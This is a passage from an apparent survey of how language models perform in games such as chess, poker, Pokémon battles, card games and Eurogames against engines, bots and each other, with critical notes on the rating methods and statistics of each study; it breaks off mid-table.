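### Game Arena's ratings

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran two Game Arena chess tournaments, one from the normal starting position and one from set openings, to compare models available in February 2026. The main ratings come only from games between those models.

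| Model | Normal start | Set openings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Elo measures only differences between players, and this scale sets zero at its weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, so these ratings can't be read as human ratings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 1325 means that it rated 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2. If a weaker model had entered and finished 300 points below DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have rated 1625 without playing any better. The 316-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and o3 corresponds to an expected score of about 86% for Gemini in games between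 the two.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also matched models against Stockfish at several skill levels to connect this scale to an outside one. They took reference ratings for those levels from CCRL, a group that rates chess engines by playing them against one another, and interpolated between them to estimate a model's rating. For example, a model whose results place it halfway between levels rated 1400 and 1600 would get about 1500. They caution that the method is less reliable for models weaker or stronger than the levels tested. Their leaderboard uses only the internal scale, so the calibration does not yet provide a figure to compare with other studies.

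### Why the ratings disagree

The model o3 has a rating in four of these studies, and the numbers range from 758 to 1948.

| Study | o3 | Random mover | Maia-1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues, low effort | 758 | −122 | – |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 1009 | – | – |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 1334 | 400 | 1628 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1948 | 1524 | 2220 |

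Much of the disagreement comes from the rating pools, the groups of players whose games define each scale. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues the work of Kolasani and colleagues, warns that ratings from different pools are not comparable, even between chess.com and FIDE. Rating gaps to a shared opponent are more informative. Maia-1100 is 272 points above o3 in ChessArena and 294 points above it on the Lichess-scale leaderboard, which imply expected scores for o3 of about 17% and 16% against it. The agreement may be partly luck, because Liu and colleagues describe their Maia-1100 as using Monte Carlo tree search, whereas the leaderboard's version does not search.

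The random mover is a less dependable reference point. It is 880 points below o3 on the scale of Kolasani and colleagues and 934 below on the Lichess-scale leaderboard, but only 424 below in ChessArena. The leaderboard's developer set the random mover's rating at 400, without measuring it, because Lichess gives no lower rating. In ChessArena, the random mover may have kept a high rating because many weak models lost to it by forfeit.

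Giving models a list of legal moves also raises their ratings. In ChessArena, the list raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating by 203 points, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking's by 87 and GPT-4.1's by 63. The intervals with and without the list overlap for all three models, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Some models depend on the list far more. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary by the chatbot Claude of a benchmark with the same name, reports that a list raised the share of legal moves from 8% to 73% for a version of Claude Opus.

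The penalty for illegal moves can matter even more. Game Arena allows three retries before the model loses the game, but the Lichess-scale leaderboard allows only one. If 2% of a model's first attempts were illegal and each retry failed 30% of the time, the model would forfeit about 21% of 40-move games with one retry and about 2% with three.

Forfeits hurt a rating most when the opponents are weak. A model that forfeits 21% of its games cannot score more than 79%, even against an opponent it would otherwise always beat. A 79% score corresponds to an Elo advantage of about 225 points, so if a random mover is rated 400, the model's rating from games against it could hardly exceed 625. The random mover on the Lichess-scale leaderboard has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Since random players rarely give checkmate, most of those wins must be forfeits.

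Effort settings can separate two versions of the same model by more than a thousand points. The leaderboard lists these ratings, with the number of games in brackets:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | – | 623 (34) | 1963 (51) | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 649 (36) | 1866 (27) | 1755 (18) | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 (47) | 464 (41) | 378 (38) | 501 (55) |
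| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1225 (23) | 1507 (21) | 1587 (23) | 1495 (17) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 1864 (14) | 1996 (61) | – |

The two Gemini models improved greatly with a one-level increase in effort, probably in part because they forfeited less often. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made a legal move at the first attempt 95.2% of the time at medium effort and 99.7% at high effort. GPT-5.5 did not improve with more effort.

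These factors still leave some results unexplained. As of July 2026, *ChessBench* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 1149 and GPT-5.5 second at 1119, a gap of 30 points. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, the same two models are about 1,500 points apart. The two sources also disagree on which model plays more legally. ChessBench multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move, and GPT-5.5 scores higher, at 0.890 to 0.810. On the leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview makes more legal moves at every effort setting listed. Differences in the prompts may explain these discrepancies, but neither set of figures is enough to confirm that. GPT-5.5's strength at chess is therefore much less certain than either rating suggests.

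### The distance to a full-strength engine

CCRL's *Blitz Rating List* (2026) rated Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, at 3792 in May 2026. That is about 1,550 points above Gemini 4 Carbon's Lichess rating and 1,800 above GPT-6 Astra's. The ratings come from different player pools, so these gaps are only a rough guide. If the gaps were accurate, Gemini 4 Carbon would be expected to score one point in about 7,500 games against Stockfish, and GPT-6 Astra one in about 31,000. Stockfish has since become stronger.

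The models also lose to Eubos, a much weaker engine. Eubos rates about 1,400 points below Stockfish 17.1 by the same rough comparison, and no model on the leaderboard has beaten it. It plays with 15 minutes for the whole game plus ten seconds per move, a normal time limit for a human player.

Puzzles test move choice without requiring a model to get through a long game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish. In December 2025, every frontier model scored below 40%. Five human players tried samples of 20 puzzles. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. The samples were somewhat harder than the full set, so the models of that time were at best close to the weakest of the five players. In October 2026, Epoch AI re-ran the models it could on a revised test, whose scores are not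 exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

Playing chess at a given strength has also become cheaper for language models. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview costs about $1.13 per game at medium effort. Gemini 4 Argon, released eight months later, has almost the same rating at medium effort and costs about $0.10 per game. Researchers can now afford hundreds of games with a model of that strength, enough to replace rating intervals of several hundred points with much narrower ones.

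## Other board and card games against graded bots

Chess has stronger engines and more published advice than almost any other game, so chess results may not carry over to other games. In BotzoneBench (February 2026), Li and colleagues tested models in eight games against bots from Botzone, an online platform that hosts about 213,000 game-playing programs. They ran 6,403 games with five flagship models from 2025 and three smaller Qwen3 models.

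### How the ladders work

Level 0 of every ladder is a bot that moves at random. To qualify for a higher level, a bot typically had to win 70% to 90% of its games against the level below. If the gaps in strength were smaller, it would take too many games to tell the levels apart, and if they were larger, every model might stop at the same level. Each level has one, two or four bots, depending on how many the platform could supply.

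A model moves up a level when it wins at least half of its games, not counting draws. Its rating is the first level at which it falls short. Above level 0, it plays 32 games per level in the board games and 64 in the card games, taking each seat equally often. Every model gets the same shuffles.

The table below gives each model's level and its wins and losses there. It uses the game records in the appendix to Li and colleagues' paper because the published percentages are inconsistent. They define a model's progress within a level as twice its win rate there, so that 100% means it is ready to move up, but they label the same figures win rates in the caption of their results table. The records generally fit the doubled rate. GPT-5.2's 87.5% in Gomoku, for example, comes from 14 wins and 18 losses. A few scores fit neither definition. The caption also lists 100 matches per pairing, but the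 records contain 32 or 64.

| Game | DeepSeek-3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 3 (5–27) | 3 (10–22) | 3 (14–18) | 5 (4–28) | 3 (12–20) |
| Ataxx | 3 (10–21) | 3 (12–20) | 3 (15–17) | 5 (11–21) | 3 (7–24) |
| Reversi | 2 (3–28) | 2 (7–23) | 1 (11–19) | 4 (12–20) | 2 (3–29) |
| Chess | 1 (0–32) | 1 (0–32) | 2 (0–32) | 1 (0–32) | 1 (0–32) |
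| Texas Hold'em | 2 (30–34) | 2 (23–41) | 1 (30–32) | Passed all 3 | 1 (31–33) |
| Fight the Landlord | 1 (27–37) | 2 (24–38) | 2 (20–42) | 4 (16–47) | 2 (23–40) |
| Mahjong | 2 (14–30) | 2 (10–31) | 2 (9–34) | 3 (25–31) | 1 (14–22) |

The eighth game is tic-tac-toe, in which Gemini was the only model to draw all 32 games against a perfect bot.

### What the records show

Gemini 3 Pro Preview clearly led the other models in most of these games. At level 3 in Gomoku, it won 28 games and lost 3, while none of the other four models won more than 14 of 32 games. At level 2 in Fight the Landlord, it won 44 games and lost 20, while every other model that reached that level lost more games than it won.

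Chess is the exception. GPT-5.2 was the only model to pass level 1, with three wins, 28 draws and one loss, then lost every game at level 2. The other four flagship models lost all their games at level 1. In Game Arena's chess tournament, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro Preview rated almost 400 points above GPT-5.2. The board format may be part of the reason, though neither study tested this. BotzoneBench writes each piece as a four-character code, such as PWF1 for a white pawn that has already moved, and leaves out the earlier moves.

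The Hold'em ladder hardly distinguishes between the models. Each match lasts 20 hands, and Gemini passed the three levels with records of 32–28, 32–32 and 32–30. If one of its wins at level 2 had been a loss, it would have stopped there. GPT-5.2 stayed at level 1 with a record of 30–32, only two wins fewer than Gemini had against the same bot. If the games were independent, a model as strong as the bots at every level would pass all three about one time in six. In Game Arena's far longer poker matches between models, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that only GPT-5.2 had a winning record against every opponent.

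Leaving draws out of the win rate also produces some odd promotions. Qwen3-14B won one game of mahjong against random movers and drew the other 31. That counts as a 100% win rate, so it moved up to level 1, where it won four games, drew 39 and lost 19.

Li and colleagues also looked at how the models played mahjong, a four-player game in which, under their rules, a winning hand must score at least eight points from a list of some 80 patterns. Gemini was the only model that added up these points in its written reasoning, and it completed 38 different patterns, compared with 28 to 33 for the others. Li and colleagues take this variety as a sign of more flexible strategy, but Gemini may have completed more patterns just because it won more often. The five models rank in the same order by number of different patterns as by mahjong wins, except that DeepSeek-3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied on wins.

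The models also differed in how often they passed in Fight the Landlord when they could have played a card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 28% of its decisions and Qwen3-235B in 2%, but their records at level 2 were almost the same.

### Why levels differ between games

Gemini's level 5 in Gomoku is a better result than its level 5 in Ataxx, a board game in which players convert enemy pieces by moving next to them. Each ladder has its own starting point and its own steps. Li and colleagues give the average percentile of each level's bots among all the bots that Botzone ranks for the game:

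| Game | Level 1 | Level 3 | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataxx | 7th | 9th | 42nd (level 6) |
| Gomoku | 12th | 23rd | 96th (level 6) |
| Reversi | 18th | 34th | 82nd (level 6) |
| Fight the Landlord | 9th | 63rd | 98th (level 4) |
| Mahjong | 20th | 71st | 98th (level 4) |
| Chess | 57th | 86th | 100th (level 4) |
| Texas Hold'em | 25th | 100th | 100th (level 3) |

In Gomoku, Gemini beat bots at about the 37th percentile and lost to bots at about the 72nd. In Ataxx, it narrowly beat bots at the 16th percentile and lost to bots at the 33rd. Li and colleagues call the top models comparable to mid-to-high-tier game programs in several games, which is fair for Gomoku but not for Ataxx.

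Apart from the random mover, the chess bots start at a much higher level. The weakest of them is already in the upper half of the ranking, so a model that is somewhat better than random has no suitable opponent. This helps explain the rows of zeros.

Percentiles are also not comparable across games. The published ranks imply pools of about 1,100 bots in Ataxx, 20 in Hold'em and seven in chess. University courses use Botzone, so the larger pools may include many student programs.

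### A card game with unpublished cards

A model's training data may include a great deal about Gomoku or poker strategy. To avoid this, Alrashed and colleagues invented a trading card game for TCG-Bench. They published the rules and the software that runs the game but kept the 30 cards used in the tests private.

Each player starts with ten life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. Champions stay on the table and attack, spells take effect once, and tricks lie hidden until something triggers them. A player has about 3.5 legal moves per turn on average, and a game lasts about 11 turns. Before it plays, the model receives a description of what the cards do, but it has no record of how other people have used them.

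The opponent runs *k* random playouts for each legal move. It cannot see the model's hand, so in its simulations it gives the model a copy of its own hand. The models' average win rate fell from 35.8% at *k* = 1 to 2.5% at *k* = 1,000. This decline levels off too soon to be exponential, though Alrashed and colleagues call it that. At the rate of decline between one and ten playouts, the models would have won almost no games at 100. Beyond ten playouts, the opponent needs about ten times as much computation to halve the models' win rate.

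Even at *k* = 1, most models scored below 50%. The best score in the results table is 53.4%, by Grok 3 Mini. Alrashed and colleagues conclude that the models play worse than a random player. To do that, a model must choose bad moves, because the harness replaces an unreadable reply with a random legal move. But when they used a parser that searches the whole reply for a legal move, Qwen3-235B's win rate against two playouts rose from about 20% to 33%. The recovered moves were evidently better than random ones, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

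To measure the effect of prior exposure, Alrashed and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 records of strong play in the game, mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate against the five-playout bot nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%. The model may have memorized some of the game data, but the training could also have taught it general tactics or the answer format. Testing the trained model on a fresh set of cards would help separate these explanations.

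Keeping the cards private has limits too. The descriptions go to the company running the model unless it runs on the researchers' own machines. Alrashed and colleagues plan to replace the cards if they leak and expect old and new results to remain comparable, but their data suggest otherwise. Against the two-playout bot, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and 19% with a second set they had published. A replacement set would therefore need its own calibration.

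An easier defence is to keep a known game and change its content. *clembench-2024* (2024) created new instances of its language games, such as new target words for Wordle, and found a correlation of 0.71 between the old and new model rankings. Alrashed and colleagues object that the best strategy for a known game stays the same however often the words change. New cards also change the strategy, but nobody plays the resulting game outside the benchmark, and TCG-Bench does not yet have a human reference score.

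Some of the paper's figures are also unreliable. The text gives Qwen3-32B 21.5% against five playouts in English and 11.2% in Arabic, but the full results table gives 17.5% for both. The paper's main finding of a large gap between languages depends on the difference reported in the text.

### Pokémon battles

Pokémon battles combine hidden information and chance with simultaneous moves. Each turn, each player chooses to attack or switch to another member of their team without seeing the opponent's choice. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports about nine options per turn and 20 to 100 turns per battle. Parts of the opponent's team remain hidden until they come into play, and attacks have random effects.

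In Pokémon battles, researchers mostly use three simple programs as opponents, all described in *VGC-Bench* (2025). One moves at random, and another always uses its most powerful attack. The third scores each option with a weighted sum of factors such as remaining health, accuracy and type matchups (fire beats grass, for example). *PokeLLMon* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 against a heuristic bot and reported that models sent a grass-type Pokémon to face a fire-type.

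Results for unaided models are scarce. *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025) reports win rates over 50 battles of 18% for a player choosing random moves, 62% for a Gemini Flash model and 71% for a Gemini Pro model, both with reasoning turned off. The paper presents this as a comparison with a random player, but the opponent must have been stronger than that, since two random players would each win about half their battles. The 71% is also puzzling because 71% of 50 battles is 35.5 wins. Both models probably play better than random, but the results support little more than that.

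The strongest evidence comes from models with some help. In *Porimon*, Zhuo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran 500 battles for each pairing using GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, with random teams to reduce the effect of team choice. A basic version of their agent, modelled on PokéLLMon, looks up type matchups and move descriptions and receives a log of recent turns. Its Bradley–Terry rating was 0.499 higher than the rule-based bot's, which implies a win rate of about 62% against that bot. The full version also calculates exact damage ranges, and its rating implies a win rate of about 67%.

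These results show that a cheap model with reference data can beat a simple set of rules. It is unknown how much of its margin the model would keep without the data, because every agent in the study had some. Models do better with more elaborate help. *PokéChamp* (2025), which combines a model with minimax search, won 84% of its battles against the best heuristic bot. In a 2025 competition with more than 100 teams, Karten and colleagues found that specialist programs based on learning or search outperformed the language-model entries.

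### Poker against solver-based bots

The strongest poker programs approximate a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player poker with alternating seats, an equilibrium player cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Programs called solvers approach an equilibrium by simulating huge numbers of hands and gradually shifting towards the actions that would have done better.

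In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) matched language models against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial agent that is only partly hand-designed because it combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with a neural network trained by self-play. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em without tools or calculators, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. To remove much of the luck from the results, the researchers used AIVAT, a method that estimates how far the cards and the agent's random choices favoured one side and subtracts that amount. This cuts the spread of results to about a third, so 5,000 hands are as informative as about 50,000 unadjusted ones.

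Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, later tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against the same agent. They also entered a bot that follows rules written by experienced poker players and uses no language model. The table combines both studies, with intervals computed from the standard errors. (The main results table of Provost and colleagues gives one standard error for some models and two for others; the appendix is consistent.)

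| Player | Result per 100 hands, in big blinds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | −13.2 | −18 to −8 |
| Rule-based bot | −13.2 | −17 to −9 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high effort | −16.0 | −22 to −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −22 to −12 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | −17.8 | −25 to −11 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 | −27 to −11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −29 to −12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | −35 to −26 |
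| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | −71 to −44 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | −76 to −46 |
| Folds every hand | −64.6 | −68 to −61 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | −162 to −111 |
| Random mover | −284.9 | −314 to −255 |

For comparison, a strong professional typically wins about five big blinds per 100 hands against ordinary opponents. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand, and GPT-4o did about as well as a player who always folds. The best models of early 2026 lost far less but still lost heavily.

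The rule-based bot's result is the most relevant for comparing models with hand-designed programs. The bot always takes the first action its rules allow, and it did as well against this opponent as GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, at about 30 cents a hand. However, the two did not play each other, and equal losses to a third player do not guarantee that they are evenly matched.

The same caution applies to Slumbot, a solver-based bot that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018. GPT-5.5 lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, but the difference is within the margin of error, and Slumbot played its match in 2022. A long enough direct match would settle which is stronger. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports matches of only 100 hands per model against Slumbot. The tiny Qwen3-1.7B won 2.8 big blinds per hand, more than 50 times a strong professional's rate, while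 GPT-5 roughly broke even. Over 100 hands with no adjustment for luck, chance alone can easily produce a result of that size.

Training for the game seems to help. *SpinGPT* (2025), a language model trained on poker decisions, beat Slumbot by 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 30,000 hands, with a margin of error of 12.9.

Some of the unaided models' losses come from misreading their cards. GPT-5.3 misread its own hand about 2% of the time, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain only part of the gap.

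GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, so a match against it also fails to penalize some predictable habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who picks at random, but would lose every round to an opponent who noticed. Similarly, GPT-5.3 responds to an opening raise by raising again only with its very best hands, so an attentive player would know when to fold. Its losses to a player who exploited this could be larger than those in the table.

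### Which patterns hold across the games

The games differ in hidden information, chance and length, and all three affect how a result should be read.

| Game | Hidden from the player | Source of chance | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Nothing | None | 40 moves per player |
| TCG-Bench | Opponent's hand and tricks | Shuffled deck | 11 turns |
| Texas Hold'em, 20 hands | Opponent's two cards | Shuffled deck | 50 decisions |
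| Pokémon battle | Parts of the opponent's team | Random effects of attacks | 20 to 100 turns |

In BotzoneBench, the flagship models lost every chess game at their final levels but came close to even in Hold'em. Chance explains much of this difference, so it is weak evidence that the models cope better with hidden information. The stronger player wins nearly every time in chess, but luck can hide a difference in skill over a short poker match. GPT-5.3 lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, which is an expected loss of about three over a match of 20 hands, while luck commonly moves the result by 40 or more. On a rough calculation, a player losing at that rate would still win about 47% of such matches.

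TCG-Bench shows that chance and hidden cards do not always let a model win close to half its games. Its games are short and the deck is shuffled, yet a simple program with 1,000 playouts per move won more than 97% of them. The program can examine each option thoroughly because there are only three or four legal moves per turn, and the models have no published strategy to use. Both may contribute to the result, and the study cannot separate their effects.

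Extra reasoning cut GPT-5.4's poker losses from 57.5 big blinds per 100 hands without it to 17.8 at extra-high effort. In TCG-Bench, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's win rate against a bot using one playout from 46.0% to 52.4%, but lowered it against a bot using five playouts from 17.2% to 11.0%. The effect of model size was also mixed. Larger Qwen3 models generally ranked higher in BotzoneBench, and the smallest failed to get past the random mover in five of the eight games. In TCG-Bench, however, Qwen3-32B did better than the much larger Qwen3-235B at every setting that both played.

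Bots using simple expert rules are still strong opponents in some of these games. They matched GPT-5.5 in poker but lost in Pokémon to a cheaper model that had reference data. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-5.5's poker results were better than GPT-4's by more than 100 big blinds per 100 hands.

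## Games with three or more rivals

Most of the games so far had two players, so a model's result depended on its own play and its opponent's. With several opponents, the result also depends on how they treat one another. A careless rival can let another player win, and a model can look strong because one of its opponents is very weak.

### Scores at a larger table

Win rates depend on the number of players, since an average player wins one game in three at a table of three and one in eight at a table of eight. They also do not distinguish between finishes below first place. Zhang and colleagues use the pairwise placement score, which accounts for the whole order of finish.

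In a three-player match, first place scores 100%, second 50% and last 0%, so different records can produce the same score. In a side study by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 58.3% over 18 matches in each of two harnesses. It finished first seven times, second seven times and last four times in one harness, and six, nine and three times respectively in the other. Someone who cares only about winning would prefer the first record.

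Both measures depend on who else is playing. In an extreme example from *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), six language models played Texas Hold'em at eight-player tables with two trivial bots. One bot bet all its chips whenever it could act, and the other folded whenever it could. Over 1,000 hands, each of the six models won a net 402 to 700 chips per hand. The all-in bot lost 3,321 chips per hand, which accounted for about 99% of the models' winnings.

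Poker is zero-sum, so if those six models had played only one another, their average profit would have been zero. The models adapted sensibly to the reckless bot by folding 80% to 90% of the time, as a player would when waiting for strong cards. But their profits are almost no evidence of how they would do against competent opponents.

### The rules of Cattle Trade

Müller and Müller's Cattle Trade benchmark has 40 animal cards, four for each of ten animals, and a game lasts 50 to 60 turns. On each turn, a player either auctions a card from the deck or challenges an opponent for an animal they both own.

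In an auction, the other players bid in multiples of ten coins. The auctioneer then either takes the highest bid and hands over the card, or pays the bidder the same amount and keeps it. A high bid may therefore enrich a rival, and a low one may let the auctioneer keep the card cheaply. If nobody bids, the auctioneer gets the card for nothing. A winning bidder who cannot pay must reveal all their money, and the auction starts again. Nobody gives change, so a player who owes 60 coins and has only a 100-coin card pays 100.

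In a challenge, the player places money cards face down. The opponent can see how many cards there are but not their values, and some money cards are worth nothing. The opponent can accept the money without looking at it and give up the animal, or make a face-down counter-offer. After a counter-offer, the players swap offers, and whoever offered more takes the animal. One animal card changes hands, or two if each player has at least two of them.

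Suppose a challenger offers two worthless cards for an opponent's cow. If the opponent accepts, the challenger gets the cow for nothing. If the opponent counters with ten coins, the challenger receives the coins but loses a cow of its own.

Every player starts with 90 coins. The bank gives each player another 50 when the first donkey comes up for auction, then 100, 200 and 500 for the next three, so late bids can be much larger than early ones.

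Only complete sets of four score. Their values range from 10 for chickens to 1,000 for horses, and the final score is the total value of a player's sets multiplied by the number of sets. A player with cows (800) and horses (1,000) scores 1,800 × 2 = 3,600. A player with sheep (250), goats (350) and pigs (650) scores 1,250 × 3 = 3,750, although each of these sets is worth less than either of the first player's. If the first player also completed the chickens, its score would rise to 1,810 × 3 = 5,430. The last card of a low-value set can therefore be worth a very high price.

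These rules can let a player who has already lost decide who wins. Suppose that on the last turn, player A has a set of pigs and three horses, B has sets of sheep and goats, and the other two players have no complete sets. One of those two, C, auctions the fourth horse, and A makes the highest bid. If C sells, A finishes with 1,650 × 2 = 3,300 points and wins. If C pays to keep the horse, B wins with 600 × 2 = 1,200 points, and C scores nothing in either case.

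Game players call this *kingmaking*. Müller and Müller did not measure how often it happened. It might not favour any particular player over many games, but a bot that always made the same choice in such positions would keep helping the same kind of rival.

### Six cheap models against three programs

Müller and Müller wrote three programs to calibrate the game. All three are deterministic, and each follows a different idea of what matters.

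| Program | In auctions | In challenges |
|---|---|---|
| TrackerAgent | Estimates each opponent's money from past events and bids just above it; pays to keep a card only if the card completes a set | Fits its offer to the opponent's estimated money |
| SetRaceAgent | Bids hard for nearly complete sets and ignores animals it can no longer complete | Goes after cards that advance a set, whatever the cost |
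| EconomyAgent | Spends at most a set fraction of its money per turn and avoids paying a rival who is ahead | Bluffs only if a counter-offer seems unlikely |

In 70 of the 242 games, all four players were language models. In the other 172, one model faced three programs. Six models each played 28 of these 172 games, four against each of seven line-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the remaining four and won one.

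The table shows the six models' wins in their 28 games. The other columns come from a different set of 98 games, the 70 between models and 28 in which a model faced one copy of each program.

| Player | Wins in 28 games | Points per coin spent | Auctions with an overbid | Bids made with no rival bid to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 (67.9%) | 1.77 | 0.00% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 14 (50.0%) | 1.46 | 0.35% | 6.8% |
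| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 (14.3%) | 0.74 | 0.47% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 (10.7%) | 0.70 | 0.49% | 75.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 (7.1%) | 0.69 | 0.87% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0 (0.0%) | 0.23 | 1.20% | 78.5% |
| TrackerAgent | – | 1.55 | 0.00% | 58.7% |
| SetRaceAgent | – | 1.46 | 0.00% | 67.0% |
| EconomyAgent | – | 0.78 | 0.00% | 59.6% |

Together, the six models won 42 of their 168 games, which is the 25% expected of players as strong as the programs. But two models did at least twice as well as an average player, and the other four did much worse than average.

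The models' results also depended on which opponents they faced. They did worst against line-ups with two copies of TrackerAgent, where only Gemini 3 Flash won more than half its games. They did best against line-ups with two copies of EconomyAgent, where every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won a larger share of its games. Four games per model and line-up are very few, but five of the six models showed the same tendency, which makes it more credible. A study using only one of these line-ups could have made the same models look considerably better or worse.

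Müller and Müller also ranked the players over the 98 games with TrueSkill, a rating system for games with any number of players. Gemini 3 Flash came first at 30.1, followed by TrackerAgent at 28.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 28.0 and SetRaceAgent at 27.3. They conclude that Gemini 3 Flash clearly outperforms every program. The ratings alone are not enough to show this, because its 1.4-point lead over TrackerAgent is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 1.6 points. The 28 games against programs are better evidence, since Gemini 3 Flash won 19 of them and its three opponents won the other nine between them.

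### How the weaker models played

None of the programs ever bid more than it could pay, but every model except Gemini 3 Flash did. This *overbidding* was rare, though Müller and Müller list it among the main failures of the weaker models. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite overbid in only 1.2% of auctions, which with a 40-card deck is less than once every two games and too rare to explain 28 losses in a row.

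Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's ordinary bids were a bigger problem. On average, it bid more than twice the value of the complete set for a single card, both early and late in the game. Gemini 3 Flash bid about a quarter of the set's value early on and two and a half times its value towards the end, when one card could complete a set and raise the multiplier. TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent increased their bids similarly. Paying far more than an animal's face value can therefore be good play late in the game, but a player who does it from the start soon runs out of money.

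Several models also kept raising their own bids when nobody else was bidding. In one auction, DeepSeek V3.2 went from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds as the only bidder. Müller and Müller caution against treating the rate of such raises as a sign that a model mistakes its own bid for a rival's. An auction ends only when all the bidders pass in the same round, and a player may raise on purpose because it badly wants the card or expects a rival to return. The three programs raised their own bids in 59% to 67% of their bids. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom did so but won only two games.

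Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly started challenges after spending all its money. In one game it had nothing to offer when it challenged an opponent for a goose, and the opponent needed only ten coins to beat it. An offer worth nothing can make sense when the opponent has no money either and so cannot outbid it, and Gemini 3 Flash made offers of this kind. Müller and Müller describe these challenges from individual games but do not count how often each model made them.

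All seven models were cheap, and Müller and Müller ran them at low reasoning effort with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The prompt explained the penalty for overbidding but did not advise the models to check their money before bidding. The programs also had their usual advantage of exact data and arithmetic. More reasoning might have helped, although Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came second among the models while writing about 14,800 tokens per game, roughly a twentieth as many as Gemini 3 Flash.

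### Ten Eurogames

Zhang and colleagues tested stronger models in DECE, published in October 2026. Its ten games are Eurogames, strategy games in which players build their own holdings while competing for shared cards, tiles or spaces. In Splendor, for example, each card a player buys makes later cards cheaper. In Azul, players draft coloured tiles, and where they place each one affects how many points later tiles score. The players cannot talk or negotiate, so they affect one another only through their moves.

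In the three-player matches of the main study, each of the 12 configurations played every game four times from each seat. GPT-5.6-Sol had the best average placement scores, followed by Qwen3.8-Max in Qwen Code. A ranking based on any nine of the ten games correctly predicted which of two configurations would do better in the tenth 83.9% of the time, so a good deal of a configuration's strength carried over from game to game.

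GPT-5.6-Terra's average of 50.2% was middling, but its results varied widely between games. It scored 79.2% in Brass: Birmingham, a game of industry and transport networks, and 33.3% in Azul. Zhang and colleagues looked for a type of game that suited it but found none. For instance, it did well in several economic games but came tenth of 12 in Splendor, where players also build an economy.

Results from a single game are much less stable than averages across games. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split each game's matches into two random halves and compared the rankings from each half. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement averaged 0.69 in Ark Nova but only 0.18 in Splendor.

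It is unclear whether the number of players changes who is best. In Splendor, the rankings from two-player and three-player matches were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The extra opponent could be the reason, but two sets of three-player Splendor matches also hardly agree with each other, so the difference could be noise. In Brass, the correlation between table sizes was 0.70. DeepSeek V4 Pro in the DSH harness still improved from 29.2% with two players to 75.0% with four, on 12 matches at each table size, though Zhang and colleagues point out that its opponents also changed.

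### Programs in the same ten games

Zhang and colleagues ran another 180 matches to test programs against the language models. A random mover, a heuristic bot and an ISMCTS search program each played 60 matches, six of each game, against two models at a time. In each game, every program met each of the 12 configurations once.

| Game | Median decisions per match | Random mover | Heuristic bot | ISMCTS | GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenCode |
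|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brass: Birmingham | 394 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
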